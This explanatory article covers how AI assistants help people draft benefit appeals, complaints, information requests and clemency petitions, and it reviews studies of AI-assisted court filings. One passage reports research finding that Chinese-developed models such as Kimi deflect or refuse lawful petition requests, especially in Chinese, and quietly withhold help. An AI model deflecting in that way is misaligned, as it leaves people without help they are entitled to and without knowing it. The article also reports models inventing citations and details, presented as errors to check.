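# AI help with petitions, appeals and campaigns addressed to the state

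## What petitions to the state are and what an AI assistant can do with them

A petition is a request by a person or a group that a public authority act, reconsider a decision or show mercy. The term covers appeals against refused benefits, complaints about officials, requests for government files and pleas for pardons, as well as lists of signatures. Scribes, lawyers, trade unions and members of parliament have long helped people with such texts. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many people have turned to AI assistants, which converse with users and draft text on request. Each assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it.

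Suppose a woman in Leeds has severe arthritis and applies for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. The Department for Work and Pensions turns her down because its assessor thought she could cook and wash without help. She can ask the department to look at the decision again for free, which is called mandatory reconsideration. According to the government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, she usually has one month from the date on the decision letter, and if she writes, her letter must arrive within that month. She gives the date of the decision and her personal details, and explains which part of the decision is wrong and why. She can support those reasons with a specialist's report or a care plan, but a factsheet about arthritis or a sick note isn't worth sending.

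The office must then reconsider and send her a notice with the outcome, the reasons and the evidence behind it, but it has no deadline for doing so. Citizens Advice, in *Challenging a PIP decision*, tells claimants that the notice can take several months and that few decisions change at this stage. Once she has the notice, she has a month to appeal to a tribunal independent of the government, where a judge hears both sides and more decisions change. A claimant could easily miss the risk that the office looks at the whole claim again, so the benefit can go down or stop as well as go up. The woman in Leeds gets nothing now, so she has nothing to lose, but a neighbour with a partial award could end up with less.

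### Six kinds of petition

Her appeal is about whether the decision was right. If she is angry about lost paperwork or months of silence, she needs to make a complaint instead. The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP complaints statistics to December 2025* defines a complaint as dissatisfaction with the department's service, and the department will not investigate complaints about policy or law. Under the procedure that the Department for Work and Pensions (2014) published and still updates, she complains first to the department, then to an Independent Case Examiner, and then, if a member of parliament agrees to pass the complaint on, to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. An ombudsman investigates bad administration and recommends a remedy. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Media FAQ* gives a wait of up to seven months for complaints about government departments. In 2024–25,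 the Ombudsman upheld, at least in part, three quarters (545) of the complaints that needed a detailed investigation.

She can also make an information request to find out how many PIP claims the department refuses in her region. If the government proposes to change the PIP criteria, she can comment on the proposal. And she can start a campaign, an effort to get many people behind one demand. On the British parliament's own petition site, she would need five supporters before the staff check and publish her text, according to *How petitions work* by UK Government and Parliament. She could not use the site for her own claim, because the chair of the Petitions Committee, writing in PoliticsHome, lists individual cases among the petitions the committee turns away. She would have to ask for a change to a rule instead. The rules in *Petition Parliament and the government* also bar petitions that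 name staff of public bodies below senior management, so she would have to leave out the assessor's name.

A pardon request is further from her situation. It asks an executive, such as the American president, for a form of clemency that forgives an offence.

These petitions differ in ways that matter to anyone drafting them. The table uses British examples where possible and American federal ones for rule comments and pardons.

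| Kind of petition | Must the office answer? | Time limits | Does the text become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit appeal (UK) | Yes, with a reasoned decision, and the claimant can then go to a tribunal | One month for the claimant at each stage; none for the department | Not normally |
| Complaint to the Ombudsman (UK) | Yes, though the answer may be that there will be no investigation | Twelve months for the complainant, with some discretion | Not under the complainant's name |
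| Information request (UK) | Yes, with the information or a legal ground for withholding it | Twenty working days for the authority | Often, since many authorities post their replies online |
| Comment on a proposed rule (US) | Not to each person; the agency must deal with significant points when it issues the rule | A closing date, often 30 to 60 days after the proposal | Usually, online |
| Pardon request (US) | No reasons, and no decision by any date | None for the president | Usually not, though a grant is public |
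| Campaign on Parliament's site (UK) | A government response at 10,000 signatures; MPs consider a debate at 100,000 | Six months to collect signatures | Yes, from the day it opens |

A benefit appeal has a deadline, so whether the petitioner appeals at all can depend on getting a draft quickly. A pardon request has no such deadline, but the state doesn't have to explain a refusal, so a weak application may fail without the petitioner learning why. In the public kinds of petition, errors and angry phrases remain visible. A campaign also has what political scientists call collective-action potential, meaning that it helps people organise as well as state an opinion.

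### The right to petition

Constitutions protect petitioning in different words. The US First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the people's right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances". This protects sending a petition but does not oblige anyone to reply. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that policymakers need not listen or respond to what citizens send them on public issues. When an American or British office must reply, the duty usually comes from an ordinary statute on benefits or freedom of information.

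Article 41 of China's constitution promises more, but its wording is a poor guide to how safe the right is to use. Citizens may criticise any state organ or official and may file complaints about unlawful acts or neglect of duty. The responsible organ must establish the facts and deal with the complaint, and nobody may retaliate against the citizen who made it. But Chinese courts do not strike down official acts for breach of the constitution, so a petitioner who is ignored or punished cannot enforce these guarantees there. The article also forbids citizens to fabricate or distort facts in order to make false accusations, and officials judge what counts as distortion.

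### Three burdens, and what an assistant can do about each

Petitioning takes work, even where it is safe and an answer is certain. The public-administration scholars Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey named this work administrative burden and divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each cost to capabilities of AI agents, which are language models with some autonomy and access to tools such as web search.

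Learning costs are the effort of finding out how the system works. The woman in Leeds has to discover that reconsideration comes before the tribunal and understand why the assessor's findings led to a refusal. An assistant can explain the decision letter in plain language, compare her circumstances with the entitlement rules, and search for benefits she has never heard of.

Compliance costs are the practical work of writing the letter, filling in the form, collecting the medical reports and submitting everything by the deadline. Language models can help most readily with the drafting. An agent with access to the petitioner's files and a web browser could also gather the evidence, work through the government's website and keep track of the deadline.

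Psychological costs are the strain of dealing with the office. She may have to tell a stranger on each phone call why she cannot wash her own hair, then wait weeks without news. An assistant that stores her case history can spare her some of the retelling. Schmitz and colleagues add that an agent could check on progress and handle follow-up calls or rejections, so that she hears about the case only when she needs to act.

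This describes what the technology can do, but Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how much relief claimants get. Their evidence suggests that current use is more modest. They collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a rise in the number or complexity of requests to AI. In almost all of them, a model had written text and a person had done the rest by hand. They saw no sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. The sample is somewhat skewed because they were looking for flooding, meaning surges of requests that strain an office. It would miss people who only ask an assistant what a letter means, since they add nothing to any office's workload.

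### How common this is

Developers' usage records capture some of that quieter help. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, used automated classifiers to sort 14,653,926 interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Schmitz and colleagues interpret that work as showing that about 1% of requests to Gemini were for help in dealing with government. Even 1% is substantial, given that the Gemini app alone has more than 900 million users a month and people spend very little of their lives on official business. In American conversations unrelated to paid work, the share about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. About half of these conversations took place outside ordinary office hours.

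Petitions are only part of that 1%, and nobody has published their share. *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026) presents Google's breakdown of the category: 40.1% licences, fines, fees and taxes; 26% civic obligations and participation, including jury duty and voting procedures; 16.5% government services; and 15.4% social services. An appeal over PIP would probably fall under social services, along with simple questions about who qualifies. These finer shares are also rough. When Iscenko and colleagues tested their system on artificial non-work conversations, it recovered the exact detailed label for only 23.7% of the clusters, although human reviewers of real clusters accepted 92.2% of such labels as reasonable.

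In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated statistically how much of the text in 687,241 consumer complaints came from a language model. Americans had sent the complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that handles grievances against banks and lenders. The share rose from 1.5%, which is the method's false-alarm rate, to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. It was slightly higher in areas with fewer university graduates (19.9% against 17.4%), which is consistent with the idea that assistants help people who find official writing hardest. These figures are now two years old, and the true share could be higher than 18%, because Liang and colleagues suspected that the levelling off at the end might come from newer models whose prose is harder to detect.

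### User, operator, developer and government

When the woman in Leeds asks for help with her letter, others also have a say in the response she gets. If she uses a chat service on an advice charity's website, she is both the user, who types, and the petitioner, in whose name the letter goes out and who bears its consequences. If her daughter types for her, the daughter is the user, but the mother is still the petitioner, who stands to gain or lose the benefit.

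The charity is the operator. It built the service on another company's model and gave it standing instructions, perhaps to discuss only benefits and never to predict how a tribunal will rule. The developer is the company that trained the model and decided in general what it should help with. The user may want the most forceful letter possible, while the charity worries about liability for bad advice and the developer worries that its product will turn up in a political scandal.

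The government both receives the petition and makes the laws that bind the operator and the developer. This is unusual for a writing task. An employer has no power over what an assistant may put in a job application, but a state may well have that power over the petitions its ministries receive. China uses it openly, through rules that require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

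### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. This teaches it how to write an appeal letter, but gives it no policy about when to write one. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations and on judgments, by people or by other models, about which of several answers is better. If this training rewards declining a request for bomb-making instructions, the model will tend to decline that request and others that resemble it. It can therefore turn down a lawful petition that looks too much like something it learned to avoid, even if no one ever gave it a list of forbidden petitions.

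Besides training the model, an operator can also steer its answers with standing instructions, which the model receives as text before the user's message. Separate filters can check the question or the answer and block it. Liu and colleagues use "guardrails" to mean the rules and safeguards that determine when a model declines, and they point out that it matters where a restriction is placed. A filter in a company's service affects only the people who use that service, while a restriction trained into the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, is present in every copy that anyone downloads.

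An AI assistant can fail a user by refusing, which means saying explicitly that it won't do what she asked, or by deflecting, which means withholding the help without saying so. For example, if she asks for a letter, it might give her only a general account of her rights or refer her to official channels. Such a referral is harmless, and even useful, if she also gets the letter, but it is a deflection if it replaces the letter. She at least knows to try elsewhere after a refusal, whereas a deflection may leave her thinking she has had all the help there is.

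Liu and colleagues asked Kimi, a Chinese-developed model, for help organising a lawful petition. Kimi gave a detailed plan when the request named a Canadian city, but when it named Chinese cities, Kimi gave no plan and directed the user to officially approved channels. Liu and colleagues call this a refusal, though the sentence they quote from the reply is about citizens' right to express opinions in accordance with the law and does not explicitly refuse. Across their wider experiment with Chinese-developed models, deflections and similarly evasive answers made up 23% of replies to political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore have missed much of the help withheld in Chinese.

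## Turning a person's account into an accurate appeal

Even when an assistant agrees to help, the petitioner's first message rarely contains what the office needs. The woman in Leeds might type this:

> They've turned me down for PIP again and it's a disgrace. I can't do anything for myself and the assessor didn't listen to a word. Can you write them something strong?

A model can turn a person's account into a fluent, indignant appeal in seconds, but the appeal would probably fail. It would include no dates, wouldn't explain why the assessor was wrong about any particular task, and would repeat a claim ("I can't do anything for myself") that the person's medical records might contradict. A good assistant asks questions before drafting. It should start with dates, because a missed deadline can make everything else pointless.

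### The decision and its deadline

The assistant should notice the word "again". Suppose the department refused one claim in 2025 and a second this autumn. The assistant needs the date printed on the newer letter, which is 9 November 2026. She has been counting from the 16th, when the letter reached her, but the month runs from the printed date, so her request has to arrive by 9 December. If she is typing on 2 December, she has a week, less the time in the post. She could telephone to ask for the reconsideration and send her reasons afterwards. If she had come a month later, the assistant should have asked why she was late, since the department can accept a late request for a good reason such as a stay in hospital.

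In December 2010, an Oregon court found Berman, the prisoner in *Berman v. Matteucci*, guilty except for insanity of arson, burglary and reckless burning. More than twelve years later he filed a federal habeas petition, which asks a judge to rule that the state is holding someone unlawfully. The law allows one year for this. Berman argued that his year should start in April 2023, when ChatGPT helped him see that the maximum-sentence policy for disabled people in his position might be unconstitutional. He said AI had not been good enough to tell him this earlier.

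The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Example of a Pro Se Litigant Trying to Use ChatGPT (Unsuccessfully)* reprints the core of the ruling. The one-year filing period can start later for a prisoner who discovers new facts, but Judge Michael Mosman held that a new understanding of old facts doesn't count and that ignorance of the law doesn't pause the period. (The order gives both January and December 2011 as the date the conviction became final, but the petition was long overdue either way.) Mosman dismissed the petition for good without deciding whether the argument had merit.

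An assistant that began with the dates would have found the problem at once. It could then have asked about the few things that pause the filing clock or excuse a late petition. A state application pauses the clock while it is still open, according to Resch in *Ninth Circuit Announces State Habeas Petition Remains 'Pending' for Purposes of AEDPA*. Kim (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Grants Equitable Tolling Under AEDPA Where Attorney Abandoned Prisoner*, reports that an appeals court excused a late petition because the prisoner's lawyer had gone silent for nine months and prison officials had delayed his papers. Both exceptions depend on information that the prisoner has and the assistant lacks, so the assistant has to ask.

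### The right country, office and rule

The assistant also has to know where she lives. LawNow, a Canadian legal education publication, warns people in Alberta that AI answers may be based on the law of British Columbia, Ontario or the United States. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) identifies jurisdiction, timing and procedure as weak points of generic tools. An American who is refused disability benefits has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, so an answer based on American pages could lead the woman in Leeds to send her request a month late. Even "the UK" is too broad, because Scotland has replaced PIP with its own benefit and procedure.

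The next step is to identify who can change the outcome, which at this stage is the Department for Work and Pensions. Her member of parliament can write to the department but can't award her the benefit. She wants a new decision that awards it, so the letter can leave out her anger at the assessor's manner.

The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013 list ten daily-living activities, and a claimant needs eight points across them for the standard rate of the daily-living part of PIP. Needing another person's help to prepare or cook a simple meal is worth four points, and needing help to wash her hair is worth two, for a total of six. If her appeal covers only cooking and washing, the two tasks the assessor wrote about, she could win on both and still get no money. The assistant therefore has to ask about the other eight activities. If she also can't put on her own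 socks and tights, needing help to dress her lower body adds two points and brings her to eight.

Under the regulations, she counts as able to do something only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as she needs to, and in no more than twice the time someone without her condition would take. In general, a difficulty earns points only if it applies on more than half the days in the period.

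The useful questions are narrow. What happens when she tries to chop an onion? On how many days in a normal week does her daughter have to do it for her? Has she tried a knife with a thick handle? The last answer could hurt her, because if a special knife would be enough, she gets two points for cooking instead of four. The assistant should still ask, because the department may well raise the point, and she is better off answering it in the letter than first seeing it in the refusal.

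### Invented details and exaggeration

Even with good answers to work from, a model may add details the person never gave. Letters of this kind often name a consultant and describe a fall in the kitchen, so a draft may include both even if she mentioned neither. It is much safer for the model to leave a visible blank for her to fill, such as "[date of your specialist's report]". She should then read the draft line by line and strike out anything she could not explain to a judge.

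Exaggeration is harder to catch, because the user has often asked for it. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a police officer who uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the highest sentence and the "most tear-jerking" victim statement. The attacker's four-year sentence stood, but the Court of Appeal judges condemned the method and the force took the officer off frontline duty. If a claimant writes in her own appeal that she can never cook, then tells the tribunal about a Sunday lunch she made, the judge may start to doubt the parts of her account that are true.

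Suppose the first draft contained this passage:

> I am completely unable to cook, wash or dress. My consultant has confirmed that I need constant care, and the assessor ignored the law.

The consultant has confirmed nothing of the sort, and "completely" is false. After the questions, the passage might read:

> Please reconsider your decision of 9 November 2026. I got no points for preparing food, washing or dressing, and I think that is wrong. On about five days a week I cannot grip a knife or lift a pan of water, so my daughter chops the vegetables and drains the pan. I have tried a thick-handled knife, but I still need her help. I cannot raise my arms far enough to wash my hair, so she washes it for me. She also helps me dress every morning by putting my socks and tights on for me. On the other two days I can cook a simple meal, slowly. I enclose my specialist's report of 14 October, which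 describes the damage to my hands and shoulders. I am asking for the standard rate of the daily living part.

The tone is milder, and she concedes that two days a week are better. But the official can match nearly every sentence to an activity in the regulations, and the concession makes the five bad days easier to believe.

### Citations that do not exist

The corrected passage cites no case law. It doesn't need to at this stage, since the department must apply its own regulations anyway, and leaving cases out removes the risk of fabricated case citations. A fabricated citation is a law, case or source that a model has invented or misdescribed. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

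The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on such material. It held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company that analysed the download, put the total at 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

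Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* had already found this a year earlier in the same database. In Canada, a separate search published by Law360 Canada found 211 non-existent cases in decisions from 42 courts and tribunals.

| Decisions counted | Total | Involving people without lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 274 | 160 (58%) |
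| United States, to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 1,492 | 885 (59%) |
| Canada, January 2024 to March 2026 (Law360 Canada) | 111 | 87 (78%) |

Fewer cases have been recorded in Britain. The count in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales for 2026 alone that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

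These figures show that the problem is common and growing, and that it often affects people who have nobody to check their work. They are not error rates, because they leave out fake cases that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many sound filings people wrote with AI. They also don't prove that laypeople are more careless than lawyers, because the share of people without lawyers in these figures depends partly on how many people represent themselves in each court.

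Besides checking that each cited case exists, someone has to open it, find the passage, and make sure that it supports the point and is still good law. In January 2026 a Kansas appeals court warned a self-represented party whose filing, by Charlotin's count, contained three invented cases, two real ones that it misrepresented and one that a later court had overturned. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for making these checks with American records.

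Output from a paid specialist product still needs checking. Many such products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a set of documents and the model then writes from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this type. Newer systems may do better, but an American appeals court was still dealing with errors from one in April 2026.

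### Sanctions

Lawyers can face heavy penalties. Among the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was just over $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer lost a case over false AI citations and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them.

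Courts are often more lenient with people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving AI mistakes in a year. Six involved self-represented parties, and none of the non-lawyers received a big fine. In one Alberta case, the judge ignored the false citations and imposed no costs, according to Charlotin's entry. But leniency isn't guaranteed. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) compares how three state appeal courts handled AI errors by people without lawyers. One dismissed the action, another awarded thousands of dollars in legal fees and the third gave a warning.

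The duty to check is also the same for everyone in the American federal courts. In *Polinski v. United States*, which the law firm Ropes & Gray includes in its tracker, the judge reminded a man suing the government without a lawyer that he had to confirm that the authorities he cited existed. Anyone who finds a false citation after filing should tell the court immediately. Vaquill notes that when the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*, it wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

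### Keeping proof

The woman in Leeds should keep a copy of the letter and everything she encloses, and send it by recorded delivery. If she phones, she should write down the date, the time and the name of the person she spoke to. These records matter if a letter goes missing. They can also support a complaint about delay. The prisoner in Kim's report won partly because officials had been slow with his papers, and that kind of claim needs dates. An assistant can set up the log and remind her to chase a reply. It should never write "sent by recorded delivery on 3 December" unless she has told it so.

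### Narrower tools

Several organisations have tried to reduce these errors by building assistants that answer from a small set of trusted pages. One of the best documented is Beagle+, a chatbot from People's Law School, which provides public legal education in British Columbia. Before launching it in 2024, staff tested seven versions on 42 difficult questions from real people. According to the school's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025), three lawyers judged whether each answer was safe, meaning accurate on any point that could affect someone's rights or next steps, and separately judged how valuable it was.

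The first version, on GPT-3.5, gave 35 safe answers out of 42, and the last, on GPT-4-turbo, gave 41. Usefulness improved far more, from one "very valuable" answer to 25. Much of this improvement came from the model itself, since switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo with the same instructions raised the number of very valuable answers from 10 to 25. But the final version's one unsafe answer was "very unsafe", and a user who received it would have no way of telling.

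Other published accuracy figures for Beagle+ differ. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes a rise from 70% to 90% after a change of model, while Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, gives 99% in legal conversations. Neither explains how the figures were calculated. The 42-question test is small and its models date from 2023, but its method is published. Legal experts had also read through more than 5,300 of the chatbot's exchanges by early 2025, which probably helped its users more than any single accuracy figure did.

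Alaska's courts had more trouble with AVA, a chatbot about probate, which is how a dead person's property is passed on. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), a project planned for three months took well over a year. The developers had instructed the chatbot to use only its own knowledge base, but it referred people to the alumni network of an Alaskan law school, though the state has none. The team wrote 91 test questions, then cut them to 16 because checking the answers by hand took too long. Twenty queries cost about 11 cents under one set-up, so the main expense was staff time. Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, had wanted AVA to match the human helpers at the self-help centre but gave up that goal.

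AVA, the Alaska Court System's virtual assistant, opened to the public in January 2026 (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026). According to the court system's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it answers only from the court's own pages and links to them in each answer. It can't review a document or tell people what to do in their case, and users must not enter personal details.

Those limits prevent many of the errors above, but they also rule out much of the help that the woman in Leeds needs. A similar tool for PIP could give her the deadline and the right form, but it could not ask about her hands or notice that she was two points short. Tools that stick to general information are safer partly because they leave the hardest step to the user, and many users will then take that step with a general assistant that has no such limits. A tool that asks those questions and lets the user contact a person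 might be a better compromise. In British Columbia, the Justice Education Society's *LegalHelpBC Services* offers an AI chatbot that draws on 20 trusted sources, alongside human navigators whom people can phone or text. *Legal aid tool at UBC helps students ask better questions* (Carolino, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia tool that responds to a law student's case scenario by prompting the student to ask better questions, without giving the answers.

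For information requests, finding good precedents can help more than writing well. Brazil's federal government publishes the requests it receives and its replies. The journalist Luiz Fernando Toledo used these to build L-AI Bot, which tells people how agencies have treated similar requests before they file their own. Toledo admits in *L-AI Bot, a chatbot that hones Brazilian information requests before they’re filed* that early versions made many errors and gave no sources. He then had a model summarise more than 800 appeal decisions under fixed headings, such as the agency, the information requested and the reason for the ruling, and made the bot link to the full decision in every answer. He reports that the answers became much more precise, but gives no figures. The link is the most useful part, because a requester can open the decision and check whether the bot has described it correctly.

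### How people without lawyers fare in court

Court records come closer than tests of chatbot answers to showing what happens to people who write their own claims, although they rarely show who used AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which a party had no lawyer was roughly 11% for about two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all of the increase came from people bringing claims without a lawyer, and the number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline.

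In their model, a person hires a lawyer if the price *p* is no higher than *V*, the value of the better result a lawyer would get plus the effort saved. If AI makes doing it yourself easier by an amount *a*, *V* drops to *V* − *a*, and the people whose *V* was only just above *p* stop hiring lawyers. The share of people without lawyers should therefore rise most in kinds of case where many were already close to managing alone. Roughly as the model predicts, the share rose sharply in civil rights and foreclosure cases, where the main job is to tell a story clearly, and hardly moved in patent and securities cases.

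Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused this, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they attribute too much of it to AI. It points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that stopped bringing cases on behalf of ordinary people. The debt explanation fits poorly, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, and the number of defendants without lawyers went down. The agencies' retreat is a better alternative explanation, since it would push people to bring their own claims and the biggest jump came in 2025.

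The response also casts doubt on the AI detector that Shah and Levy ran on 1,600 complaints. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain the rise in the flagged share to 18% in early 2026. But the sample includes complaints by lawyers and under-represents people without lawyers, so the 18% doesn't measure how many self-represented people use AI.

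The extra claimants don't seem to have done much better or worse. Shah and Levy compared only cases with at least 180 days of follow-up, so that quick dismissals among recent cases would not skew the results. Among cases that ended within those 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%. Outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because more people are going to court and the results are similar, more people in total get a settlement.

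*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) comes closer to comparing AI users with others. The study flagged complaints by self-represented people that had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words that AI tends to use. Flagged complaints had more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4 in the rest. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the other side had answered. Only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment either way, too few to show whether they won more or less often.

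These results don't show that AI made the cases worse. The flag also catches people who write that way without AI, and 79% of flagged complaints came from first-time filers, compared with 70% of the rest. People with weak claims may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot after lawyers have declined their cases. But the results are evidence against the idea that legal-sounding text with many citations wins cases. In Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, reports better pleadings from people without lawyers, but also a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that the cases it cited did not exist.

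Benefit claims have not followed the general trend. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of Social Security plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT came out. One possible reason is the distinction Shah and Levy draw between complaints and reviews. An American who takes a disability refusal to federal court has to find a legal error in the agency's existing record, and a clear account of daily hardship helps little with that. The woman in Leeds is in a better position because both the department and the tribunal can reconsider the facts, and she knows better than anyone what she can do with her hands.

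## Pardon and clemency requests

Clemency is mercy granted by a president or governor. Nobody is entitled to it, whereas the department owes the woman in Leeds her benefit if she scores eight points, whatever its staff think of her. Clemency can be a pardon or a commutation, which shortens the sentence but leaves the conviction in place. Because the executive is free to refuse, the petitioner has to write mostly about himself and less about any mistake in the decision.

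Federal officials generally assume that a petitioner's conviction was correct, according to *Pardon Attorney* (2018), a chapter of the US Department of Justice's manual. For a pardon, they consider the person's conduct since the sentence, the seriousness and age of the offence, remorse, and any practical need, such as a professional licence. The petitioner must normally wait five years after conviction or release before applying. The usual grounds for a commutation are an unduly harsh sentence, serious illness, old age, or unrewarded help to investigators. A petitioner who seeks a pardon on grounds of innocence faces "a formidable burden of persuasion".

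### What the petitioner has to write

Suppose a man is eight years into a fifteen-year federal sentence for driving drug shipments for his cousin. He can ask for a commutation using the US Department of Justice's form, *Petition for Commutation of Sentence*. According to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Petition for Commutation of Sentence* (2025), his case manager can give him the form. The form's official approval expired on 30 November 2026, so he should ask whether there is a newer version.

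A prisoner can file for clemency only if he has no appeal or other court challenge pending, unless he is under a death sentence. He must describe his role in the crime, how and why he got involved, and everything he did, even if he pleaded guilty to only part of it. He must state whether he accepts responsibility. The remaining questions cover his other arrests, his reasons for asking, what he has done in prison and his plans for release. If he isn't an American citizen, a shorter sentence may simply mean he is deported sooner.

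For an Illinois conviction, he would petition the governor instead. Illinois Legal Aid's *Writing an executive clemency petition* describes a longer petition that includes his life history from birth. The Illinois entries below on court review and reapplying come from *People ex rel. Madigan v. Snyder*, a 2004 Illinois Supreme Court ruling, and the state's corrections code.

| | Federal commutation | Illinois pardon or commutation |
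|---|---|---|
| Format | Official form, typed or handwritten | Typed essays; the review board does not accept fill-in-the-blank forms |
| Account of the crime | In the petitioner's own words, covering all his conduct | In the petitioner's own words, for each offence |
| Other record | All other arrests and convictions | Every arrest in any state, including serious traffic offences |
| Hearing | None in ordinary cases | Public hearing on request, with up to four witnesses |
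| Penalty for lying | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine | Prosecution for perjury, a felony; the petitioner signs before a notary |
| After a refusal | No appeal; new petition after one year | No court review of the governor's choice; new petition after one year, or sooner with significant new information |

*Statistical Analysis of Presidential Pardons* (Pace, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined 287 federal pardon files from 2001 to 2012. Officials had recommended a pardon in 5.6% of cases, after weighting to match the real caseload. The successful petitioners had waited an average of 21.4 years since conviction or release, against 12.6 years for those turned down. About 30% of them had a lawyer, compared with 17% of the others, though that gap could just about be chance. Officials closed 21% of petitions at the first review, where they apply technical criteria. An AI assistant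 could help people avoid some of those closures, but it can't change how much time has passed since the offence. These files predate chatbots, and no study measures AI's effect on clemency outcomes.

### The cost of admitting guilt, and of denying it

If the driver knew about the drugs, he can say so and get some credit for it. But if he has always said he thought he was carrying car parts, and that is true, a confession would be a false statement to the government, which is itself a crime. The confession would also stay on file. The department doesn't normally release petitions, but it can when the law or "the ends of justice" require it, and the president can publish the White House's copy. If new evidence later took the driver back to court, prosecutors could quote the confession against him.

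The ban on pending challenges keeps most federal petitioners from confessing in the middle of an appeal, but it can also cause them to miss the deadline for a challenge. A federal prisoner normally has one year from the final judgment to ask the trial court to set aside the sentence, and a clemency petition doesn't extend that deadline. Someone newly sentenced would be unwise to give up a court challenge to qualify for clemency, which few people get.

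A petitioner asking for commutation can take a position between confession and denial, because he can argue about the length of the sentence. The driver could write that the jury found he knew, that he still says he didn't, and that fifteen years is more than others got for the same work. He could accept responsibility for what he did, such as taking cash for night drives and asking no questions. Officials may think he is playing down his guilt, which won't help him, but this is better than confessing to something he believes is false.

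Americans often say that accepting a pardon is a confession. The idea comes from *Burdick v. United States* (1915), in which a newspaper editor refused to name his sources to a grand jury because he might incriminate himself. The president pardoned him to remove that excuse, the editor turned the pardon down, and the Supreme Court held that he could. The court also remarked that a pardon "carries an imputation of guilt; acceptance a confession of it".

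A century later, a district judge relied on the Burdick remark to dismiss Clint Lorance's habeas petition. A court-martial had convicted Lorance, an army officer, of murder after he ordered his platoon to fire on three Afghans, two of whom died. He accepted a pardon while the petition was pending, and the judge ruled that he had in effect confessed. The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in *Lorance v. Commandant* (2021). The appeal judges read the remark as describing how a pardon makes someone look in public, and pointed out that presidents have even pardoned the dead, who can't confess. Brian Kalt, a law professor interviewed for PolitiFact's *Does getting pardoned equal a confession of guilt*, also thinks the confession reading rests on a misunderstanding.

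The Lorance ruling is narrow. Lorance's pardon did not require a confession, and the judges accepted that a president could impose that condition. It also helped that he had claimed innocence in his letters asking for clemency. A petitioner who had signed a statement saying "I accept full responsibility" would find it much harder to argue that accepting a pardon was not a confession. For the driver, the wording of the petition is therefore a greater risk than accepting the pardon.

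A pardon may not clear a person's name. Barr (2026), in *Why Even a Presidential Pardon may not Wipe the Slate Clean*, reports that federal judges disagree about whether to dismiss the charges after a pardon. One appeals court threw out the convictions of five anti-abortion activists whose appeals were still open. In June 2026 a New York judge refused to do the same for Michael Grimm, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes and served his sentence.

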